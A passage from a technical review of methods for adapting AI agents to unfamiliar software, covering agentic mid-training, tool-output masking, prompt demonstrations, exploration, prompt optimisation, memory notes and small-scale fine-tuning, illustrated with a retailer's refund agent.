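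Results on the larger model, Super, are mixed. After 280 billion mid-training tokens and full SFT, its clearest gain was on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks written from scratch (not the DeepSWE-preview model), where its score rose from 11.7% to 15.7%. SWE-bench Verified rose from 72.9% to 74.3%, but Multilingual fell from 69.0% to 67.9% and Pro from 53.9% to 51.8%. Singhal and colleagues do not treat the declines as a consistent effect, because after short SFT the two models were level on Pro and the mid-trained one was slightly ahead on Multilingual. This is reasonable, but they put run-to-run variation at about 1 point for both Verified and Pro, so the 2.1-point loss on Pro deserves as much weight as the 1.4-point gain on Verified.

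### Cheap measures that did not track the result

The NVIDIA team's tests of base models, which need no SFT, show why such measures can mislead. In LoCoDiff, the model must reproduce a file's final state from its full edit history. Lightning's base model reproduced none of the 198 files exactly, but it reproduced 21.5% after 100 billion tokens of mid-training and 26.8% after 500 billion. Over the same stretch, its SWE-bench Verified score after SFT rose from 64.1% to 64.5%.

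LoCoDiff scores are also easy to raise on their own. A run of only 10 billion tokens, half of them edit histories, scored 29.8%, more than the full 500-billion-token run. LoCoDiff closely resembles one ingredient of the mixture, so a high score probably reflects practice on that ingredient more than how well the model will work as an agent.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), on an open model from IQuest Research, describes another common choice. The team tracks how many bits per byte the model needs to encode the recorded runs of competent agents. Fewer bits mean that the model predicts the agents' behaviour better. They use this measure alongside tests of separate skills. The NVIDIA team tried a version that scores only the decisive turns of each run. It correlated best with later results among the variants they considered, but they still did not trust it to guide their decisions.

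*Youtu-LLM* (2025) expresses more confidence in its own lightweight test, APTBench, which mostly uses multiple-choice and text-completion questions about agent work. Mid-training raised the 2-billion-parameter model's APTBench score by 13.7% and its results on six full agent benchmarks by an average of 14.4%. But the changes on those six ranged from a 2.2% fall to a 42.7% rise, so the similar averages are of little use for predicting the change on any single benchmark.

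Short SFT is a better guide to the gain from mid-training after full SFT, but not an exact one. Lightning's 100-billion-token mid-training raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 0.8 points after short SFT and 3.8 after full SFT. On Multilingual, the gains were 8.2 and 3.7 points, respectively.

### How much synthetic interaction data to use

Most agent trajectories are synthetic, meaning that an existing model generated them. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues for using only as much of this data as the model needs to be reliable on common user tasks. The team is concerned that heavy use raises scores on the targeted tasks but makes the model's responses less varied and later fine-tuning on other tasks less effective. The last effect matters most to anyone who plans to adapt the model. The team trained on trillions of tokens, including about 600 billion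 of whole-repository data, which they found more useful than single files.

The Qwen team also found that performance kept improving with more mid-training tokens when the trajectories came from the harness used in the test. Trajectories from one harness helped much less in another. Those from OpenHands, which is specialised for software engineering, transferred poorly to the more general SWE-agent, though transfer in the opposite direction was moderately successful.

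*Youtu-LLM* went much further, with agent trajectories making up about 60% of the last stage before post-training. They covered code, web research, mathematics and tool use. General text still made up over 95% of the model's total training data. Gains on APTBench were logarithmic, with a significant part coming in the first 34 billion of 340 billion tokens. After identical post-training, the model solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 12.4% for a version that had skipped the stage.

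In one experiment, they mixed 3.3 billion tokens of maths trajectories into 40 billion tokens of general data and repeated the trajectories up to five times. Scores rose up to three repetitions. At five, when trajectories made up about 29% of the mixture, planning improved slightly but calculation and error-checking got worse.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) falls between these two approaches. It rewrote 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests to resemble an agent's work, giving first the issue, then the full contents of the files the developer changed, then the edits in commit order. A language model added short explanations throughout. The training data also included 3.1 billion tokens of real runs in working software environments. With extra copies of the successful runs, real interaction made up about 6% of the training tokens.

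The starting points were Qwen2.5 base models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Trained on the real runs alone, with no SFT, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 47.1% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding the Python pull requests raised this to 54.8%. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the team concludes that performance had not yet saturated. A logarithmic curve never saturates, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data again.

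Most of the benefit of mid-training on the rewritten pull requests disappeared after SFT on 0.7 billion tokens of successful runs. Models mid-trained on the Python pull requests alone scored about the same as models without mid-training (52.9% against 53.0% for the smaller model, 56.5% against 56.6% for the larger). Adding pull requests from the most popular projects in all languages put the two models 1.1 and 1.6 points ahead of their versions without mid-training, which is consistent with NVIDIA's 0.8-point gain from natural data. Repositories and pull requests seem to add little to a coding agent's score on familiar tests when plenty of good trajectories follow, at least at the scales these teams tried.

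The recipes also differ in how they treat failed runs. The Qwen team discards them. The *daVinci-Dev* team keeps them, arguing that they contain realistic debugging, and three quarters of its real runs are failures. The Tencent team cuts a failed coding run at its first important edit or test and has a model write a new step from there. None of the *daVinci-Dev* ablations separates failed runs from successful ones, so it is unclear how much the failed runs contribute.

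### Whether to train on tool outputs

Suppose the refund agent submits its form without a reason code and the system rejects it. Training on the agent's turns alone teaches the model what to do after a rejection. Counting tool outputs in the loss also teaches it to expect the rejection. In the same way, a model that could predict what closing a ticket does to a pending refund would know the rule that cost the customer $48. The drawback is that most tool output, such as order numbers, file listings and search results, is impossible to predict or not worth predicting.

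Meta's team designed its model to learn how environments respond to actions. They trained it on over 120 million Python functions, executed line by line, to teach it how each line changes the program's variables. They also trained it on 3 million agent trajectories, using both the agent's turns and the environment's replies, but masked half of the replies at random because they showed limited diversity. They kept failed runs, since these still show how the environment behaves. The *daVinci-Dev* team applies no mask during mid-training and masks tool outputs only in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

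Singhal and colleagues mid-trained Lightning on 100 billion tokens with and without tool outputs in the loss, then gave both versions the same SFT. The version trained without tool outputs in the loss solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified and the other solved 27.5%, a large gap for a change that affects about a tenth of the training mixture. The researchers suggest that predicting long, noisy outputs takes capacity away from learning the agent's own actions.

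These findings conflict less than they appear to. The *daVinci-Dev* experiments show that adding unmasked trajectories is better than adding none, but they did not include masked training, which might have worked better still. Tencent's tests on web-research trajectories show both effects. The average APTBench research score was 26.2% without these trajectories, 27.5% with unmasked ones and 29.6% when the loss covered only the model's own turns. However, unmasked training lowered the planning score from 35.7% to 33.7%.

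On code trajectories, however, the Tencent team found that masking made only a marginal difference. That leaves NVIDIA's 10-point drop to explain, and several differences between the studies could contribute:

- **The kind of output.** A test result follows from the code that the model has just read, so predicting it may teach something. A page of search results doesn't. NVIDIA's trajectories include searches and general tool use as well as coding, while the *daVinci-Dev* runs are all software engineering in one harness.
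- **The SFT that followed.** NVIDIA ran this comparison with an earlier version of its SFT recipe, and even the better score is about 20 points below those in its later experiments. A stronger SFT stage might have repaired some of the damage.
- **The size of the model.** Lightning uses 3 billion parameters per token, against 32 or 72 billion in the *daVinci-Dev* models, which fits the explanation about capacity. But Tencent's model has only 2 billion parameters and lost little on code.
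- **The measure.** Tencent compared base models on short questions and NVIDIA compared finished agents on whole tasks, where small errors can accumulate over many steps.

None of these teams varied one factor at a time, so the cause remains unclear. NVIDIA's objection also doesn't cover all learning about how software responds, since its mixture includes 6 billion tokens of build and system logs as ordinary documents, because agents constantly read such text. Masking is the safer default for a developer without the budget to test both, because it either helped or made little difference in the direct comparisons by NVIDIA and Tencent.

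### From a better starting point to a handful of examples

A mid-trained model would suit the retailer best if its advantage grew as the adaptation data shrank. Two of the published studies allow a rough check of this because they include fine-tuning on both a smaller and a larger amount of data. The table gives the gain from mid-training in percentage points. The *daVinci-Dev* rows are for mid-training on pull requests only.

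| Model and benchmark | Gain after less SFT | Gain after more SFT |
|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Dev*, 72 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 8.4 (0.11 billion tokens) | 1.6 (0.7 billion) |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 32 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.11 billion) | 1.1 (0.7 billion) |
| Lightning, SWE-bench Verified | 0.8 (33 billion) | 3.8 (100 billion) |
| Lightning, SWE-bench Multilingual | 8.2 (33 billion) | 3.7 (100 billion) |
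| Super, SWE-bench Verified | 0.8 (33 billion) | 1.4 (100 billion) |
| Super, DeepSWE | 6.0 (33 billion) | 4.0 (100 billion) |

Four of the six rows show a change in the expected direction. In the last one, Super scored 12.4% on DeepSWE with mid-training and short SFT, compared with 11.7% without mid-training and with three times as much SFT. By the definition of data efficiency used earlier for the learning curves, that is roughly a threefold improvement, though the two scores differ by less than the benchmark's noise. The *daVinci-Dev* rows look stronger but combine two changes, because the smaller SFT set also contains different trajectories, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GLM-4.6.

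Even the smallest of these sets is far larger than anything the retailer has. The smaller set in *daVinci-Dev* holds 110 million tokens, probably a few thousand trajectories, and the model made five passes over it. Any estimate from there of the effect of five demonstrations would be a guess. The 54.8% that the 72-billion model scored with no SFT is closer to the retailer's situation, because mid-training excluded pull requests from the test repositories. But those repositories are public, so the base model had probably seen their code in pre-training, and it had already trained on the same kind of work with the same harness. The score is therefore weak evidence about performance on private software or a new kind of work.

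It is also unclear what the extra tokens would have achieved in other kinds of training. Lightning with 500 billion tokens of mid-training saw six times as much data after pre-training as the version it beat, and Singhal and colleagues did not try using the same number of tokens for longer pre-training or longer SFT. They argue that mid-training complements SFT instead of replacing it. In *daVinci-Dev*, the successful runs appear in both mid-training and SFT, so part of the gain from adding real runs may come from extra passes over the same examples. Neither team ran the comparison the retailer needs, which would give the same five demonstrations to a model with mid-training and a model trained on the same number of tokens in another way, then test both on a job that neither had trained for.

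## Adapting through the prompt: demonstrations, notes and exploration

Once the retailer has a test and a model, in-context adaptation is the easiest method to start with. It works even with models that a firm can only rent through a provider's servers, and a developer can try a new prompt in minutes and undo a bad one just as fast. The hard part is getting the right material into the prompt, whether from a clerk's recordings, the agent's exploration or its failed attempts.

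### Demonstrations

The simplest approach is to put a demonstration in the prompt before the new task. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a demonstration in which the clerk looks up the order, picks a reason code and leaves the ticket open makes those steps more likely on the next ticket. Only a few demonstrations fit in the prompt, so the harness usually retrieves the ones whose task descriptions are closest to the new task's.

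*Memory Tax* (2026) compares this method with four others, including some that distil trajectories into short workflows or strategies. It tests a 4-billion-parameter model on web, coding, tool-use and simulated household tasks. On web tasks, distilled notes could beat whole trajectories. On tool use, several of the more elaborate methods did worse than pasting in the trajectories. One plausible reason is that web trajectories are full of page text that the next task doesn't need, while tool-use trajectories contain exact argument names and formats that a summary may drop. Larger models may handle long trajectories better, so a firm should test both forms on its own tasks.

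The agent may not learn the retailer's rule from either form. The recording never states the rule, and a distilled workflow would state it only if its author had noticed it. One sentence from the clerk explaining the open ticket would help more than several extra recordings. Demonstrations can also serve as training data, and Verma and colleagues reported gains from updating a model's weights on one or two of them.

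### Exploring the software before the first task

An agent can also collect information on its own before a user gives it a task. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two reasons agents fail in unfamiliar software. One is a mismatch of format, as when an agent tries to click "Search" on a travel site whose button reads "Go". The other is a mismatch of dynamics, as when the agent clicks "Go" expecting a list of flights but the site opens a pop-up asking it to confirm the date.

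Their remedy for the format mismatch works inside the model instead of in the prompt. Just before the model converts its internal state into token probabilities, the method adds a small vector $\delta$ to that state. At each step of the episode, one gradient update adjusts $\delta$ so that the model better predicts the text already in its context:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\, \nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}(\text{current context})$$

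Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the next-token prediction error and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because the page contains the word "Go", the update makes that word more likely in the agent's next action. The vector returns to zero at the start of every episode, and each update adds about 3% to the response time. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a firm cannot use it with most rented models.

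The gains were small. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, went from 17% to 18% on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites. This one-point gain is smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points. On the 50 airline tasks of Tau-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the model went from 21.6% to 25.2%, or about two more tasks. A 32-billion-parameter version, adapted with the same settings, did slightly worse on a function-calling benchmark than it did without adaptation.

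For the dynamics mismatch, Chen and colleagues have the agent explore and write down what it finds:

1. A language model invents users with different goals, such as a first-time visitor who wants to see what happens when they search without choosing a date.
2. An agent acts out each goal, with instructions to try actions it has not yet taken. They ran ten episodes per website, with at most 30 steps each.
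3. After every action, a model compares the page before and after and writes a rule, such as "clicking Go opens a date pop-up".
4. A stronger model deletes trivial and repeated rules. This left between 18 and 53 rules per website, which go into the prompt for every later task.

The reported WebArena score for GPT-4.1 rose from 30% to 35%, and for the smaller GPT-4o mini from 12% to 18%. On tasks that span several websites, GPT-4.1 went from 2% to 23%. The results by website, in per cent, give a more complicated picture:

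| Tasks | Number | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with rules | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 37 | 33 | 18 | 26 |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31 | 27 | 12 | 14 |
| GitLab | 180 | 48 | 45 | 9 | 18 |
| Map | 109 | 28 | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| Reddit | 106 | 29 | 42 | 8 | 14 |
| Several websites | 48 | 2 | 23 | 12 | 12 |

GPT-4.1 scored lower with the rules on the three largest groups of tasks. Weighting each group by its number of tasks gives it about 33.8% without the rules and 34.6% with them, a gain of roughly seven tasks, so the reported 5-point gain looks too large. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini reproduces the reported 12% and 18%. On multi-site tasks, GPT-4.1 went from one solved task to eleven, but one is oddly low, since the weaker GPT-4o mini solved about six of the same tasks without the rules.

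The smaller model's results are therefore better evidence that exploration works. It improved on five of the six groups, and it did as well with rules from its own exploration (19%) as with rules GPT-4.1 collected. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 did worse on simpler websites because the rules there added little to what it already predicted and made the prompt longer. Each of those drops is only about one standard error, so they could also be due to chance.

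Exploration used about 7 million tokens per website. Spread over the 187 shopping tasks, that is about 37,000 tokens per task, close to the length of an average run in NVIDIA's corpus. Exploration would quickly be worthwhile for a busy ticket system. An earlier method trained a separate model to predict the effect of each action. It needed trajectories from 870 invented tasks and raised GPT-4o mini's score by only 1.5 points.

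This kind of exploration would probably miss the refund rule. Each written rule is based on comparing the page just before an action with the page just after it, and closing a ticket only changes its status to "closed". The cancelled refund shows up later, in the ledger. An explorer would have to close a ticket with a refund pending, check the ledger and link the cancelled refund to the closed ticket, all in a copy of the system.

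### Reflections and rewritten instructions

Failed attempts at real tasks provide more focused information. In the simplest method, the model reads the record of its failed attempt, writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and gets that explanation in its prompt on the next try. The studies of retries showed that this helps some models and hurts others, which is one reason to train models to reflect well, as LaMer and Meta-TTL do.

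Prompt optimisation applies the same idea to the standing instructions, so that one lesson serves every later task. The best-known recent method is *GEPA* (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats a loop:

1. Run the agent with one of the prompts on a few tasks and keep the trajectories, including reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs.
2. Have a language model read them and diagnose the problem in words, for example "the agent closed the ticket while the refund was awaiting approval".
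3. Have the model propose a revised prompt that addresses the diagnosis, and test it.
4. Build further candidates from the prompts on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other prompt equals or beats on every task.

The frontier matters because the prompt with the best average score may lack a useful lesson that another prompt contains. For example, one prompt might handle duplicate charges well and another might handle partial refunds well, and a merged version can keep both sets of instructions.

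GEPA's reflection step uses the whole record of a run, while RL learns only from its score, so one failed run can be enough for GEPA to produce the right instruction. The paper's RL baseline, GRPO, took 24,000 rollouts. GEPA scored substantially higher with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. It also beat MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on the AIME-2025 competition mathematics problems.

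These figures come from GEPA's developers, and the comparison with RL would be more convincing if an independent team had repeated it on long software tasks, since solving a mathematics problem doesn't require exploring a ticket system. Cutting 24,000 rollouts 35-fold still leaves almost 700, many more than the retailer's twenty attempts, though the paper also reports that a handful of rollouts can often bring a large gain. Someone must also grade the attempts. If the grader checks only that a refund form went through, the optimiser may never get feedback that closing the ticket cancelled the refund.

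A prompt rewritten around twenty tickets may also fit only those tickets. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) examines this problem with GEPA as a baseline, and notes that few studies measure how much of the gain on the training tasks remains on new ones. Before testing, it freezes what the agent has learned, because otherwise the agent could keep learning during the test, which would make the lessons from earlier tasks look more useful than they are.

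### Notes that build up across tasks

An agent that stays in the same job can keep writing notes for months. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents worked once through a sequence of tasks on three business platforms and could save workflows and troubleshooting advice in a "skills" directory. Success rates rose on all three, by varying amounts. On ServiceNow, which firms use for support tickets and other work, the average cost per task fell by 43.7%, from about $0.78 to $0.44, because the agent no longer had to rediscover how the software worked. It used only one or two calls per task to check its notes. On ServiceNow and on ERPNext, a business-management system, the directory grew quickly during the first third of the tasks and then levelled off.

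This is close to the retailer's situation, but other results are less favourable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that on the SkillsBench benchmark, skills curated by people raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. It attributes the drop to incorrect or overly specific advice. The enterprise agents may have done better because they wrote their notes while working on the platform where they later used them.

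*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) supports that explanation. Tips extracted from past runs raised the share of completed tasks by 4.4 and 12.3 points on the two task sets they came from, and by less on held-out tasks. On one group of easy tasks, the tips lowered the agent's score from 100% to 94.4%. A firm whose work repeats can still benefit from the larger gain, but it should not expect that gain on a new kind of work.

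Notes also get worse as an agent revises them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes how each time an agent merges and summarises its notes, it can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. Suppose the refund agent starts with the note "leave the ticket open while a refund awaits approval". When it later combines this with notes on other jobs, the note becomes "leave tickets open", and the agent stops closing tickets about forgotten passwords. The study found this kind of error in a simulated household, where lessons from picking up and placing an object misled an agent that also had to clean it.

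The same study tested agents on 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. One set-up kept notes on the current task only, while the other kept merging everything learned so far into a single store. The set-up with the merged store ended with much lower scores. It accumulated overgeneralised notes at about 5 times the rate of the task-specific one, and useless notes at about 20 times the rate. A language model labelled the notes, so these ratios are approximate, but the scores don't depend on the labels.

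The retailer can guard against this by keeping refund notes separate from other notes and by saving the original trajectories, so that someone can restore a condition that a summary has lost. It should also rerun its test set after heavily revising the notes, as it would after changing the model.

### How well current models learn an unfamiliar environment

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents a benchmark of short puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal without help. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click a cell or undo a move. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas introduced in earlier ones. The designers avoided language, cultural symbols and similarity to existing games so that knowledge from pre-training would help as little as possible.

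The score depends on how many actions the agent takes to finish each level. Ten members of the public tried each game. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent scores

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 20 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. The official test cuts the agent off at five times the human count, so trying moves at random earns almost nothing. Later levels count for more, with the fifth worth five times as much as the first, and an unfinished level scores zero. Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

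Scores were below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The table gives verified scores since then, in per cent, from ARC Prize's results list and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the year's results.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
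| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | not reported | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

Much of the gap between the columns comes from what the agent can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The "provider adapter" behind the higher scores also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 from the same two changes. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair. Both positions are reasonable,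 but the score with memory switched on is more relevant to a firm choosing an agent, since it would deploy the agent that way.

The best late-2026 models can therefore learn a small, unfamiliar system from their own actions, with no demonstrations and no weight updates. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), an agent using an open model on a single graphics card scored 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard. The agent tested its guesses with short batches of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits many choices in combination, including further training of the model on trajectories from the same harness.

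The scores are less useful for predicting how an agent would cope with the retailer's ticket system. In a puzzle game, most consequences appear on the next screen and the agent can start again after a mistake. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, in which case a high score would partly reflect practice at this type of puzzle. The foundation believes such training happened with its two earlier benchmarks, and cites a Gemini 3 transcript in which the model used the benchmarks' colour codes although the prompt never mentioned them. The models' thinking is also expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games.

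### Where the prompt runs out

Text in the prompt takes up space and costs money on every call. Five demonstrations of average length, 39,000 tokens each, total 195,000 tokens. If handling a ticket takes 30 calls, the model reads about 5.9 million tokens of demonstrations, almost as many as exploring a whole website took. Providers usually give a discount on text that the model has just processed. Fine-tuning costs more at the start and less per ticket, so the better choice depends on the number of tickets. Six demonstrations of this length would also nearly fill a 256,000-token context window, leaving too little room for an average run.

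Results also depend on which examples the harness picks. Retrieval by description finds tasks with similar wording, but two tickets with nearly the same wording may fall under different rules. Hand-written strategies can also fail to transfer to new tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0% either way.

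A company's full procedures manual or a year of tickets is too large to fit in any prompt, but the harness can keep such material in files and let the agent search it. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the ARC Prize's 2026 paper award with a system that stores everything the agent has seen and done and lets the agent search that record with code. Searching works when the agent knows it is missing something, but nothing prompts the refund agent to look up the rule about closing tickets.

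## Fine-tuning on a small set of trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) isn't limited by prompt space or retrieval, but it usually needs more examples than prompting does. The smallest sets in the studies below contain 78 and 100 trajectories, so a firm with five recordings would have to generate most of its training data.

### The procedure

1. Collect trajectories of the new task in the harness where the agent will work. They can come from staff, from a stronger model (the teacher) working in a copy of the software, or from the agent's own successful attempts.
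2. Filter out trajectories that would teach the wrong thing.
3. Mark which tokens the agent wrote, so that only those count toward the loss.
4. Train for a few passes over the data at a low learning rate.
5. After each pass, run the agent on held-out tasks, and stop when its success rate no longer rises.

The third step uses the masked loss given earlier for mid-training, with the weight $w_t=1$ for every token the agent wrote and $w_t=0$ for the rest. The model therefore also learns the agent's mistakes, such as the refund agent submitting the form without a reason code. *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trains coding agents on 18,000 expert trajectories, sets $w_t=0$ for such erroneous steps but leaves them in the context. The benefit may be small. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this masking to 1,500 trajectories, and the trained model gained 0.4 points on SWE-bench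 Pro, too little to distinguish from noise.

A more serious problem with recordings of human work is that they show what the clerk clicked but not why. Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and kept only the tool calls. The model trained on them solved 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41.0% when the reasoning was kept and 24.4% without fine-tuning. The 23.0% comes from a single run, but the 18-point drop is far larger than the noise. The retailer should therefore have the clerk or a language model write a reason for each step before training on the recordings.

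The choice of long runs also affects results. Shen and colleagues trained on at most 32,768 tokens per run and compared three ways of choosing 3,000 runs. Runs short enough to fit gave a score of 40.6%. Arbitrarily chosen long runs, cut off at the limit, gave 37.5%. Long runs that lost only a few steps gave 43.0%, perhaps because longer runs come from harder tasks and the last few steps of a coding run are mostly routine. In the refund task, however, the last step matters most, because the clerk leaves the ticket open at that point.

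Published studies tend to fix the number of passes in advance. Shen and colleagues made three, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Fixing the number is reasonable with thousands of trajectories, but a model can memorise a few dozen within a few passes, so the fifth step matters more with a small set. The held-out tasks must also be separate from the final test. The retailer could use invented tickets in its copy of the system, but with twenty tickets, each one counts for five points, so only a large change in the score is a good reason to stop.

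### How much data a better starting model saves

The *Kimi-Dev* comparison of four versions of one 72-billion-parameter model measures adaptation efficiency directly. The versions differ in how much training they had:

| Version | Training so far |
|---|---|
| Raw | The Qwen2.5 base model |
| Mid-trained | Plus about 150 billion tokens, mostly about code changes |
| Reasoning | Plus SFT on long worked solutions by another model, DeepSeek R1 |
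| Final | Plus RL on editing code |

The later stages taught the model to fix bugs with a fixed workflow rather than by acting as an agent. The model identifies the files that need changing in response to one prompt and writes the edit in response to another. The team wanted to know whether practising these skills separately first would help the model learn agent work faster.

They fine-tuned each version on trajectories in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed artificially created bugs. They shuffled the 5,016 trajectories once and took sets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, each containing all the smaller ones. They tested each version on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness after fine-tuning on each set, and also with no fine-tuning and after a single update on the set of 100.

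The raw model needed all 5,016 trajectories, or $1.5 \times 2^{28}$ tokens (about 403 million), to reach its best pass@1 score. The final version matched that score with 100 trajectories, or $2^{23}$ tokens (about 8.4 million), 48 times fewer tokens. The final version reached 48.6% with all the trajectories. The token counts probably include repeated passes over the data, since they average more than 80,000 tokens per trajectory, above the team's 64,000-token cap on training sequences. This would not affect the ratio if every run made the same number of passes.

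With no fine-tuning and after one update, the mid-trained version performed worse than the final one, but from 200 trajectories on the two were roughly level. So for a developer with a few hundred trajectories, mid-training alone provided most of the advantage, and the later stages mattered mainly with fewer trajectories.

The reasoning version was an exception to the pattern, getting markedly worse at 200 trajectories. The team suggests that these trajectories may have been too alike, so the model memorised them, while the final version had more transferable skills. That is possible, but they report no such dip for the other versions, which trained on the same 200. An unlucky training run could also cause the dip, and the experiment used only one shuffle of the data. At these sizes, a developer should test each new model rather than assume that more data has improved it.

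Most of the final version's advantage came from better first attempts at a fix. Over three runs on each of the 500 tasks, agents built on the raw model had a correct fix in 484 runs when they first finished editing, and gained another 94 by the end. Agents built on the final version had 605 and gained 113. First attempts therefore accounted for 121 of the final version's 140 extra successes. This split is approximate because a language model judged when each agent first finished editing, but it fits the earlier training, in which the model practised finding and fixing bugs. On two other benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Multilingual, the more prepared versions again did better when data was scarce, but the gap narrowed as the number of trajectories grew.

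The 48-fold saving came after 150 billion tokens of mid-training, more than 300 times as many as in the largest fine-tuning set. The mid-training data included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic data, which the team used four times. Half of the synthetic data consisted of simulated agent interactions, in which a model searched a repository, opened files and made edits. The model therefore saw about 40 billion tokens of agent-like work before the experiment began, roughly 100 times as many as in all 5,016 trajectories. A developer would have to reuse the mid-trained model for many later tasks to make that preparation worthwhile.

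The factor of 48 also depends on the target score. Learning curves usually flatten, so the raw model needed most of its data to gain the last few points, and a comparison at a lower score would probably give a smaller factor.

### Generating trajectories from a firm's own software

A firm with a private code repository can have a teacher generate training data from it. The usual method is to insert a bug that makes a test fail, have the teacher fix it, and keep the runs that pass the test. This works only if the repository has good tests. Shen and colleagues designed SERA, a family of open coding agents, around a method that needs none:

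1. A program picks a random function in the repository and one of 51 kinds of bug, and tells the teacher that a bug of this kind is related to the function. There may be no such bug. The teacher explores the code and changes something it considers relevant.
2. The teacher writes up the change as a pull request description.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code with only the description, and tries to make the same change.
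4. The program compares the two changes, $P_1$ and $P_2$, by the share of lines in the first that reappear in the second:

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

If the first attempt changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, $r$ is 0.6. Both runs can serve as training data. Because the instruction is vague, many of the changes tidy up code rather than fix bugs, as many real pull requests do.

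The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen 3-32B. To test specialisation, Shen and colleagues generated 46,000 to 54,000 trajectories for each of three Python projects: Django (web development), Sympy (symbolic mathematics) and Sphinx (documentation). They trained a separate student for each project on 8,000 trajectories, made up of 5,000 first attempts and 3,000 second attempts with $r$ of at least 0.5.

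They put the cost at about $1,300 per repository. At their itemised rates, 8,000 trajectories cost about $1,500 on rented graphics cards or $740 through a provider's API, including training. A firm that filters its data as they did would pay somewhat more, because it would have to generate more than 8,000 trajectories.

The table gives success rates in per cent on each project's SWE-bench Verified tasks, with the standard deviation over three seeds. All models used a context window of about 32,000 tokens.

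| Project | Test tasks | Specialised student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 52.2 ± 1.6 | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| Sympy | 75 | 51.1 ± 1.5 | 48.9 ± 3.1 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 37.1 ± 7.0 | 43.5 ± 0.6 |

The students' leads on Django and Sympy are about two tasks each, which is within the noise. Shen and colleagues have low confidence in their finding that the student matches its teacher. The Sphinx student scored lower than its teacher, but its results varied so much between seeds that this gap is also uncertain.

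Two details make the students look better than they are. The team tried three filter settings per project, and the table shows only the best one for each, chosen by its score on the same test tasks. With no filter, the students scored 49.9%, 46.7% and 32.3%, all below the teacher. The small context window also lowered the teacher's scores. With 64,000 tokens, the teacher scored 58.6% on Django, 56.0% on Sympy and 48.9% on Sphinx, while the students scored 56.6%, 48.0% and 35.6%. Shen and colleagues attribute the students' lower scores to having trained them only on shorter sequences. Overall, students less than a third of the teacher's size came close to it on Django, but fell well short on Sympy and Sphinx when both had the larger window.

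The evidence for training on a project's own code is strongest for Django. Students trained on 16,000 trajectories from other repositories still did not reach the teacher's score on Django. At 1,500 trajectories, training on Django data alone beat training on general data by a statistically significant margin. On Sympy, however, 10,000 general trajectories gave 48.9%, the same as the teacher and better than the unfiltered specialised student. The Django result is more reliable because Django has three times as many test tasks as Sympy, but it covers only one project.

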